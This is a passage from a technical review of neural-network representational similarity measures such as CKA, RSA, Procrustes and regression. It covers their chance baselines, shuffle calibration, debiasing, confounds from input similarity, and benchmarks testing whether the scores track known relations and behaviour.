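A low RSA or CKA score shows that two networks have different geometries on the tested inputs, but they may still compute the same function and contain the same information. Regression in both directions helps to narrow down the cause. If each network predicts the other well on held-out inputs, they contain the same linear information and differ only in how strongly they express it, as A and its duplicated version do. If prediction works in only one direction, as with E and F, one layer contains information that the other lacks. If it fails in both directions, the networks may still be related by a nonlinear map. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines similarity relative to a family of decoders, so two representations can differ for a linear decoder and be equivalent for a more flexible one.

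The same paper proves that representations with the same information about the input are functionally similar on every task derived from that input. The apparent contradiction with the example of F and G comes from two meanings of "functional". In this paper, representations are functionally similar if suitable readouts could perform a task equally well from either one, as they could for F and G. *Not all solutions are created equal* instead compares the outputs that the networks actually produce.

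Whether a measure should depend on implementation therefore depends on the research question. The dependence is a fault when the question is whether two networks compute the same function, and comparing their outputs is more direct. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call it a confound for this reason, but they don't consider it a fault in every case, since it can distinguish a code with one unit per input from a mixed one. Shared axes are part of the implementation, so a measure used to study them should depend on it. For example, A and C need different steering vectors for the same effect, and the core-geometry correction would hide that difference.

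Since the proofs show that function alone doesn't determine a network's geometry, something else must explain high similarity scores between independently trained networks. Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks leave little room for alternative solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that researchers usually build larger networks for harder tasks, so the room for alternatives need not shrink. Until someone measures how much of their capacity trained networks use, agreement in geometry is at least as likely to reflect how networks learn, including any preference for small weights, as the demands of the task.

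## Simulations of chance similarity between unrelated representations

Two matrices of random numbers score well above zero on several common similarity measures, so part of a high score may have nothing to do with the task or with how networks learn. Researchers find this chance baseline by simulating unrelated representations or by shuffling real ones.

### Why unrelated layers score above zero

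Suppose every unit in two layers responds to n inputs with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Because n is finite, any two units' responses almost always correlate slightly by chance. Linear CKA squares these correlations and adds them up over every pair of units, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel.

Gröger and colleagues derive the expected total. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the responses of one unit from each layer to input i, the sample covariance between the two units is

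c = [ Σ xᵢyᵢ − (Σ xᵢ)(Σ yᵢ)/n ] / (n − 1)

Squaring the bracket produces three terms. The square of the first sum averages n, because only the n products of a term with itself survive on average. The cross term averages −2 and the last term 1, so the whole bracket squared averages n − 1. Dividing by (n − 1)² leaves an expected c² of 1/(n − 1). Two layers with d_x and d_y units have d_x d_y such pairs, so the expected squared size of the cross-covariance matrix is

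d_x d_y / (n − 1)

CKA divides this by the sizes of the two layers' own covariance matrices. For Gaussian data, a layer with d units has a covariance matrix with an expected squared size of d(d + n)/(n − 1). The chance baseline is therefore approximately

CKA ≈ √( d_x/(d_x + n) × d_y/(d_y + n) )

or d/(d + n) when both layers have d units. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote almost the same formula and simulated the effect. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over that range, the formula rises from 0.07 to 0.71.

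In a very wide random layer, the responses to different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the largest entries by far in the similarity matrix are on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. The matrices of both networks have this pattern, which produces the extra agreement between them.

Measured CKA is also too high when two layers do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true CKA of two such layers is, say, 0.25, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same.

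Width matters only to the extent that a layer's activity fills it. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review an older statistic called the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA. Its exact average over all possible shuffles of one layer's rows is

√(β_x β_y) / (n − 1), with β = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of a layer's principal component i. The effective dimensionality β is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the width if it is spread evenly. A layer with 4,096 units but a β of 50 has a baseline of only 0.05 against a similar layer, again with 1,024 inputs. The figure of 0.8 is therefore a warning about what can happen, and the baseline for a trained network has to come from its own activations. Gröger and colleagues did this for pairs of vision transformers on the same 1,024 images. The score needed to exceed chance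 rose with the pair's total width, with a correlation of 0.88.

The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on layer width. If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.01. RSA also stays near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, because a correlation subtracts the average distance from each list of distances before comparing them.

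### The same effect in regression

Linear regression has a similar baseline when researchers fit and score the map on the same inputs. After centring, one unit's responses to n inputs form a vector with n − 1 free dimensions. The predictor's d units span d of these, and the in-sample R² is the share of the target's squared length that lies within them. For a random target, this share averages d/(n − 1), and it reaches 1 once the predictor has n − 1 units. Kornblith and colleagues showed that wide layers can always be mapped onto each other exactly, and this formula gives the average fit to a random target for narrower ones.

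The table compares the baselines for two unrelated Gaussian layers of equal width with 1,024 inputs.

| Measure | 128 units | 512 units | 1,024 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Regression R², same inputs | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing on held-out inputs removes the inflation in regression, because weights fitted to accidental correlations do not predict new responses. They make the predictions worse than guessing the mean. With 512 predictor units and 1,024 training inputs, ordinary least squares has a held-out R² of about −1 on an unrelated target, and a strong ridge penalty raises it towards zero. Researchers lose this protection if they try many layers or penalties and report the best result on the test inputs.

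### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare all pairs and report the highest score. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If each score has a mean of μ and fluctuates by about σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + 3σ √(log M)

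This bound holds even if the scores are dependent, as long as large upward fluctuations are rare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the smaller networks and 3.5 for the larger ones. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, which reduces the effective number of comparisons.

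The size of this effect depends on σ, which for linear CKA between unrelated Gaussian layers is at most about √2/n, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, searching 2,304 pairs therefore adds only about 0.005 to the score, far less than the effect of width. With 50 inputs, it could add 0.1. In real networks, the search also tends to pick the layers with the highest baselines, so the two effects combine. Gröger and colleagues simulated models with 2 to 128 random layers, each with eight times as many units as there were inputs, and the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

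### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any of these measures. It estimates the baseline from the two activation matrices themselves:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its responses no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
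3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the original, and take the one at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest.
4. Report the calibrated score (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.
5. Compute a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, adding one, and dividing by K + 1.

Shuffling leaves the distances within each layer unchanged, so the comparison keeps each layer's width and effective dimensionality. For example, if a narrow pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and a wide pair has a CKA of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80, both have a calibrated score of 0.2, although their raw scores are far apart.

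To calibrate the highest score across many pairs of layers, researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every pair and record the maximum. They repeat this with different shuffles and compare the original maximum with the shuffled ones. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because picking the best of many pairs still favors those that scored high by chance.

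The toy networks A and B show why the p-value is useful alongside the score. Their CKA is 1, but a third of all possible shuffles of the four inputs also give 1, and the rest give 0.5. Even a perfect score is weak evidence with so few inputs.

In the main simulations, Gröger and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 128 to 4,096 and the width from 128 to 2,048. They drew the activations from Gaussian distributions and from two distributions with heavier tails, and used 200 shuffles with a 5% significance level. For unrelated layers, the method found similarity in at most about 5% of cases, as intended. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with its strength. They also tested a fixed signal with increasing noise. Raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6 even when the signal was undetectable, while calibrated scores fell almost to zero. The thresholds were stable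 after about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200.

The 5% guarantee assumes that every pairing of rows would be equally likely if the layers were unrelated. Frames from the same video or several photographs of the same object violate this assumption. The shuffling then has to preserve these groups, for example by exchanging whole videos. The calibrated score also depends on the chosen significance level, so it is not an estimate of the true CKA.

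For CKA, formulas can replace the shuffling. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) derives the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of chance scores by averaging over random rotations. These four values give an approximate threshold.

### Debiased CKA

Another approach is to remove the bias from CKA itself. Since the inflation comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, debiased CKA sets them to zero. It then recentres every other entry Kᵢⱼ as

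Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of rows i and j, and t is the sum of the whole matrix. The score is the normalized overlap of the two recentred matrices. It can be negative, and it averages about zero for unrelated layers.

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed near zero at every width in their simulation. They also compared two image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Shuffling the scans barely changed ordinary CKA, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which image a person had seen. Debiased CKA was small but positive on the unshuffled data, mainly in early visual areas, and fell to zero after shuffling.

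Gröger and colleagues' calibrated scores closely match debiased CKA, with and without a shared signal. Debiased CKA is faster to compute and needs no significance level. However, the debiasing applies only to CKA and does not correct for picking the best layer pair.

Debiasing can also introduce the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, consider data that include only some of a larger population's units. The sampled units inflate each network's similarity with itself, which is in the denominator of CKA, so the score comes out too low:

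average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (γ_x − 1)/q_x)(1 + (γ_y − 1)/q_y) )

Here q is the number of sampled units and γ is the effective dimensionality of the full population. In their simulation, two populations with 300 dimensions each had a true CKA of 1. With 200 units sampled from each, the formula gives only 0.40. Their own estimator also corrects for sampling units and recovers a value close to 1.

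This correction matters most for brain recordings, which capture a tiny fraction of the cells. In an artificial network, researchers can usually record every unit in a layer, so there is no larger population to estimate if the question is about that particular layer. The two corrections can disagree strongly. In Gröger and colleagues' simulation with a shared signal, Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above both debiased and calibrated CKA.

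### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling tests whether two layers' responses to the same inputs are related at all. It cannot show that training made them related, because similarities among the inputs can carry over into both networks' responses. For example, two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so even a network with random weights will usually respond to them in similar ways.

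In Chun and colleagues' simulation, the two populations with a true CKA of 1 are independent random linear maps of the same inputs, and neither has learned anything. If the inputs vary along ten independent dimensions and each map has 1,000 units, the CKA between the maps is about 0.99, while shuffling 1,024 inputs gives a baseline of about 0.01. Calibrating the score against this baseline would barely change it, and debiasing would not remove it either.

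Gröger and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They passed the same Gaussian inputs through unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The difference probably comes from the inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors are almost equally far apart, so they have little similarity structure for the networks to preserve. Images and sentences have far more, so the Gaussian test does not show that shuffling is enough for them.

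Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem using images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding large, independent noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original classifier and a version trained further on similar photographs had a CKA of 0.95. With 20 inputs, some of the 0.99 may be finite-sample bias, but that bias would not explain why the random pair scored higher than the trained pair.

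Their remedy is to subtract the similarity of the inputs. If K₀ is the similarity matrix of the raw pixels and K is a network's, they compute

K′ = K − cK₀

choosing c so that K′ is as small as possible. They do the same for the other network, adjust both matrices so that they are valid for CKA, and compare what remains. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

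A larger test compared 50 classifiers trained from scratch on the small photographs with one trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The researchers counted how many of the 50 were more similar to the ImageNet network than random networks were to each other. They created the random networks by either adding noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA gave a count of zero against the networks with added noise and 28% against the shuffled ones, while the corrected version gave 100% against both. In the last four blocks, neither version gave more than 4%.

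Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers differ because the two image collections contain different categories. Their correction is also less suitable for deep layers, because it assumes that each similarity matrix contains a simple multiple of the pixel similarities, and deep layers may transform those similarities in more complicated ways. In deep blocks, it helped to subtract the previous layer's similarity matrix instead, but this discards everything the earlier layers have in common.

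The correction can also remove real agreement. If two networks both pass their inputs on unchanged, they represent the inputs identically, but the subtraction leaves nothing to compare. The corrected score therefore measures only agreement beyond the geometry of the inputs, not all the agreement between the networks.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Comparing untrained networks with the same architectures and inputs shows how much similarity exists before learning. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used both untrained networks and shuffling as controls. They split the similarity matrices of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Shuffling the images set the zero point of this scale, on which trained models' dimensions scored up to 0.54.

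Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near zero, which suggests that the most widely shared dimensions of the trained models do not come from the images alone.

For a claim that training increased similarity, the relevant comparison is between a trained pair and an untrained pair. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one answers a different question, namely whether the trained network kept the structure that a random network already has. The appropriate baseline depends on the claim in this way for the other comparisons too:

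| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Two layers respond to the same inputs in related ways | The same layers with one matrix's rows shuffled |
| Some layer in one network matches some layer in another | The highest score after each shuffle of all the layers |
| Wider networks are more similar | Calibrated or debiased scores on the same number of inputs |
| Training made two networks more similar | Two untrained networks with the same architectures and inputs |
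| Two networks agree beyond the similarity of their inputs | Scores after subtracting the inputs' similarity matrix |
| Two networks share native axes | The same networks after a random rotation of one of them |

The last row is the rotation test that de Varda and colleagues use. Shuffling would not be strict enough for that claim, because geometry alone could produce a score above the shuffled baseline.

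### Noise and the amount of training data

The number of inputs used to compare two networks affects the chance baseline. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) instead study how the number of training examples affects the networks' actual similarity. They train pairs of networks on separate datasets that follow the same underlying rule but contain independent noise.

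Their theorem covers networks with two linear layers that learn to predict a noisy weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise, and let r be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Each network's hidden layer comes to depend on a single direction in the input space, and the correlation between the two networks' directions is

S / (S + 1/(r − 1)) if r is above 1

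rS / (S + 1/(1 − r)) if r is below 1

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 at r = 0.5, falls to zero at r = 1, and rises to 0.83 at r = 2 and 0.98 at r = 10. More data can therefore make two networks less similar before it makes them more similar. At r = 1, each network has just enough freedom to fit its training examples exactly, including the noise. The training data barely vary along some input directions, so fitting the noise requires large weights along them, and these weights differ between the two datasets.

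The proof assumes that the inputs in both datasets vary along the same set of directions and that training starts from small weights. Umar and Laio's simulations, with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, matched the predictions. They measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts distance ranks in the other, so the results may not apply to CKA.

ReLU networks with 20 hidden units showed the same dip when the number of training examples was close to the number of weights, although their similarity did not fall to zero. Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 also showed the dip, and randomly replacing some of the labels reduced their similarity too. The two convolutional networks in each pair started from the same weights, which probably made them more similar than fully independent networks would be.

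Among the linear networks with more training examples than input dimensions, those trained on cleaner data were more similar to each other even when their test error was the same. Training models of different sizes on one dataset changes the ratio of examples to weights as well as layer width. A trend in similarity across model sizes could therefore reflect how closely each model fits the noise in its data, and correcting the chance baseline would not remove that effect.

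## Tests of the measures on networks whose relation is known

A score above its chance baseline shows that two networks' responses are related, but it doesn't show that a higher score means a closer relation. Researchers can test whether it does on networks they have built, trained or altered themselves, because they know how those networks are related. In some tests, they check whether a measure can identify the matching network among several candidates. In others, they change a representation in a known way and track the score, or check whether networks with similar scores behave alike.

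### Picking out the matching network

The early tests checked whether a measure could match corresponding layers. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture from different starting weights, then checked whether each layer of one network scored as most similar to the same layer of another. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) adopted linear CKA because it passed this test reliably, while several other measures did not. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, later pointed out that the regression and CCA scores in that test were not cross-validated, so these measures may have failed because of overfitting.

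*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) describes a harder test with cross-validated regression. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings and take the top one as the best model of the brain. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network of known architecture to see whether the ranking would identify the right architecture. The six candidates were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to patches of an image. They recorded 3,000 units from each target layer while the networks processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects. The candidate with the right architecture had a different random seed from the target, except in the case of the MLP-Mixer, whose candidate and target had identical weights.

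Regression ranked the correct architecture first for most layers, but it ranked a wrong one first for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, the recurrent CORnet-S was the best predictor of some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. Someone who did not know the target's architecture would have concluded that it was recurrent. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, although some wrong ones scored almost as high. The margin grew when the researchers used all of the target's units. CKA can therefore detect something that networks of one architecture share across random seeds, at least when there is no noise and the candidates include the correct architecture.

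Both measures did worse when the target's own architecture was not among the candidates. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, and tested whether candidates of the target's general type scored differently from those of the other type. With CKA, they found no significant difference at one layer of VGG13, seven of ResNet34 and seven of the transformer ViT-L/16. With regression, the counts were three, six and one. Even at layers with a significant difference, the scores of the two types usually overlapped, so a researcher who compared only a few networks could reach a different conclusion depending on which ones they chose.

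The choice of images also mattered. To measure how clearly the right architecture stood out, the researchers used an index

(s − s̄) / (s + s̄)

where s is the right architecture's score and s̄ is the average score of the wrong ones. The index was lower for images of textures and noise than for objects or photographs, and they recommend more natural images. However, the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000 each. By the formula for unrelated Gaussian layers, 3,000 units and 135 inputs give a chance CKA of 0.96, which would leave the right architecture little room to stand out. The small number of images may therefore explain part of the effect.

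### Recovery after a flexible fit

Han and colleagues' targets gave noiseless responses. Avitan and Golan added realistic noise and tested a more flexible kind of comparison, in which researchers first fit each network to the data. Their data came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, the researchers multiplied the last layer's activations X by a fitted square matrix W and calculated the similarity matrix S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ. The model then chooses image a from the images a, b and c with probability

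exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

since a is the odd one out if b and c are the most alike. T controls how random the choices are. The researchers set it so that the models' answers were as variable as people's, whose majority choice matches an individual's choice only 67.8% of the time.

Researchers fitted 20 models to about 4.5 million human choices, then used one model at a time to generate artificial choices. They fitted all 20 to these from scratch and checked which best predicted choices about new images. Guessing at random would identify the generating model 5% of the time. The generating model predicted best in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand choices, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% with 4.2 million.

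Differences in the number of fitted weights do not explain the errors, because recovery did not improve when every model was reduced to 500 principal components, and so every W to 250,000 weights. The errors were also not random, as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 often scored best on data generated by another model. With ten more candidate models, recovery levelled off near 70%, and identifying just the type of training objective succeeded only 73.7% of the time.

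Avitan and Golan traced the errors mainly to the fit. The more W had changed a generating model's geometry to match human choices, the smaller that model's lead over its rivals, and a high effective dimensionality after the fit also reduced the lead. They repeated the simulations with two less flexible maps, one that only rescaled units and one that reduced the layer to ten dimensions, and with no map. With more flexible maps, the models predicted human choices better but were harder to tell apart.

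The 80% figure does not estimate how often regression would confuse two ordinary networks, because fitting the generating models to the same human choices had already made them more alike, and a choice among three pictures carries far less information than a layer's activations. But the trade-off also affects comparisons between networks, because if a map can remove many of the differences between the right candidate and a wrong one, a good fit is weaker evidence for either.

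*Measuring the Measures* (2025) found a similar pattern in unmodified vision models. It tested how well RSA, soft matching, Procrustes and linear predictivity separate families among 35 models that differ in architecture and training. Among the measures that fit a map, soft matching separated families best, followed by Procrustes and then linear predictivity, so separation fell as the maps became more flexible. This favors soft matching if the aim is to tell families apart. But if two families have converged on the same geometry with different units, a measure that doesn't separate them is not wrong.

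### Changing the score on purpose

Another way to test a measure is to try to make it give misleading scores. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues did this with CKA in a series of papers from 2022 and 2023. Davari and colleagues found that CKA is sensitive to moving the representations of a subset of inputs together, and that targeted changes can raise or lower the score almost arbitrarily without changing the network's behavior.

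Moving the activations for a subset of inputs can raise linear CKA. Suppose that, for the four inputs of the toy networks, one hidden layer contains only x₁ and another only x₂. Their CKA is 0. If each layer gains a unit that outputs 10 for inputs 1 and 2 and 0 for the other two, and the unit's outgoing weights are zero, neither network's output changes. But CKA rises to 0.9996, because almost all the variance in both layers now comes from the difference between the two pairs of inputs.

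Noise can have the opposite effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives what happens when one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong noise in many irrelevant dimensions. If the shared representation has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA falls to at most about

√(k/P)

With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.1, even though a linear map could recover the whole shared representation from the noisy one. The noise mostly enlarges the diagonal of the similarity matrix, so debiased CKA, which discards the diagonal, should be less affected.

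These changes are artificial, and training might never produce them, but they show that researchers cannot rule out such causes from the score alone. A researcher who suspects one can check whether a few inputs or a single direction dominate the variance.

Cloos and colleagues also found that there is no general threshold for a good similarity score when they optimized random noise to resemble monkey neural recordings. For each measure, they noted the score at which a decoder could recover about 90% of the task information available in the real recording. For one recording, these scores ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. They also varied between recordings for the same measure, with an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 being enough for one recording and more than 0.8 being needed for another. Artificial Gaussian data with the same variance as the recording in each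 principal component closely predicted the scores at which the optimization captured each component. A threshold from one dataset therefore may not apply to another whose variance is distributed differently.

Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, tested whether training a network for high CKA produces agreement that extends to new data. Their network classified imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain (EEG). They wanted its features to arrange the movements in the same way for different people, so they trained it to minimize

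classification loss + λ(1 − CKA)

where CKA measures the similarity between people. CKA rose within training batches. But as λ increased from 0 to 30, the average RSA between people on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

Researchers often compare agreement with a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of how much agreement the noise in the data allows. Here the gap between the two shrank by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell by 0.074 while agreement fell by less. Reporting the gap alone would have made a loss of reliability look like better alignment.

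This is weak evidence about CKA in general, because Notaro and colleagues used one type of network, three random seeds and 19 people, and compared different people's data within a network rather than separately trained networks. The penalty also had limited effect, since the final CKA on the training data stayed near 0.545 even when they increased the penalty's weight thirtyfold. The result shows that a rise in CKA during training need not carry over to new data. It doesn't show what would happen if training pushed CKA close to 1.

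### Whether similar scores mean similar behaviour

For unaltered networks, researchers usually test similarity measures against the networks' behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) required a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and to ignore other changes. They began with two simple checks of CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA on the language model BERT.

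The first check compared layers of models that differed only in their random seed. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of its own model. By CKA, the two seventh layers were more similar to each other than either was to layer 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers in this way only when they were four or five apart.

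CKA was the least sensitive measure in the second check. The researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the score showed a larger difference than the one between two random seeds. CKA reached that point only after 97% of the components were deleted, when a probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy down to 70%, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

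They then turned these checks into a benchmark. In each set of representations, they took the best-performing one as a reference and correlated the other representations' distances from it with their differences in performance. The table shows the rank correlations for some of their tests.

| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe accuracy on film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
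| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe accuracy on film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

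Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance because it was never far behind the best measure. Its average on the language tests was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. Scores differed much more between rows than between measures. The measures tracked performance well when the representations came from different layers or had lost components, but hardly at all in the last three rows, where the networks differed only in their random seeds. Those rows are the closest to a comparison of independently trained networks. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in those rows for the tests to detect a relationship.

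ReSi extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests take networks that differ only in their training seed and compare their similarity with their differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a measure separates groups of networks trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or altered training examples. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers of the same network get farther apart.

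No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used score based on how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, was the best measure for vision. A unit-matching score from Li and colleagues correlated at 0.45 with differences in predictions for one type of image classifier, but at −0.01 for BERT.

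A small change in how the matrices are prepared could matter as much as the choice of measure. *ReSi* includes Procrustes distance both with and without first rescaling the two matrices to the same overall size. For one graph network, the correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it. The version without rescaling was better at separating BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, scoring 0.86 against 0.49.

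The benchmark's known answers may also be wrong. Networks trained on different labels or shortcuts should have different representations, but nobody can fully control what a network learns. The researchers acknowledge that two networks with the same behaviour can differ internally, in which case a measure gets a lower score for correctly detecting the difference. Their main tests cover only the last hidden layer.

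In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared behaviour in more detail. They trained linear readouts on the activations of 19 vision models and compared the readouts' decisions on 20 datasets. Their ten behavioural measures included whether two models were wrong about the same images and whether they confused the same categories. Of eight similarity measures, Procrustes distance and linear CKA agreed best with behaviour, while linear predictivity agreed only moderately. Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers.

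One objection is that the set of models includes untrained networks with random filters. Readouts from these networks perform poorly, so their behaviour differs greatly from that of trained networks. A measure that only separates trained from untrained networks will therefore seem to track behaviour, even if it does not show which trained networks behave alike. Procrustes distance and CKA separated the two groups best, while linear predictivity barely separated them in the researchers' example. A fairer test of how well the measures compare trained networks would leave out the untrained ones. The last rows of Ding and colleagues' table suggest that the correlations could then be much lower.

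Bo and colleagues' test is also somewhat circular because they define behaviour by linear readouts. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA and Procrustes distance reflect how far linear readouts agree, so a good result for these two measures partly confirms that relationship. It does not show that the networks' own later layers use the information in the same way.

Representational similarity also should not be expected to correlate perfectly with behaviour. In experiments with three classes of linear maps, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found that the probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy approached 1 as their similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity supported equal accuracy too. A benchmark that rewards correlation with behaviour therefore penalizes measures for detecting real differences that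 don't affect the task.

### Disagreement over the same models

The benchmarks may matter more because the measures don't all rank networks in roughly the same order. Cloos and colleagues took recurrent networks that combined three architectures with three activation functions, and compared each network with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex. The measures disagreed about which networks were most similar to the recordings, and even about whether most networks beat baseline scores, which came from comparing altered versions of the recordings with the originals.

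Soni and colleagues also argued in 2024 that the choice of measure strongly affects which networks appear to resemble the brain. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examines whether different tests of similarity to the brain and human behaviour agree. It notes that if two metrics are highly correlated, one may be enough, but if they disagree, either they capture different aspects of similarity or at least one has a methodological fault.

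Much of the disagreement arises because the measures ignore different transformations of the networks' representations. Some of it comes from terminology, as *Mind over metrics* in The Transmitter argues when it warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. Averaging the scores would not resolve the disagreement, because two networks can share a geometry without sharing axes, and an average would not show whether they share both or only the geometry.

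### Matching readouts with different units

RSA, CKA and Procrustes may miss how individual units respond, even when all three agree. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by training small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits. Half of the networks had an extra loss that encouraged similar responses among units that responded most strongly to the same digit. This produced groups of units specialized for particular digits, while units in the ordinary networks had more graded responses to several digits. Both kinds of network, each trained with 20 random seeds, were about 98.5% accurate.

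The researchers treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs. They call the resulting arrangement of points an *encoding manifold*, which can be a smooth cloud or separate clusters. They used the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* to compare these manifolds. It is based on the best match between the distances inside one manifold and those inside the other. The table shows each condition's average scores relative to ordinary networks.

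| Measure | Ordinary training | With the clustering loss |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the first three differences was statistically significant. But in the clustered networks, each digit depended on a smaller and more distinct set of units than in the ordinary networks, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. The clustered networks averaged 28% accuracy on heavily blurred digits, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones. This difference is less certain than the differences in units and connections, because it was not significant at any single level of blur.

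When Bertram and colleagues made the clustering loss five times as strong, similarity to an ordinary network did fall, to 0.90 by RSA and 0.94 by CKA. The experiment does not isolate the effect of clustering, because the extra loss also changed other properties, including how selective the units were and how they were connected. The two kinds of network also did not come from ordinary training with different seeds. The ordinary networks had a Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of 0.958 with one another, which suggests that the overall arrangement of units was quite consistent without the extra loss.

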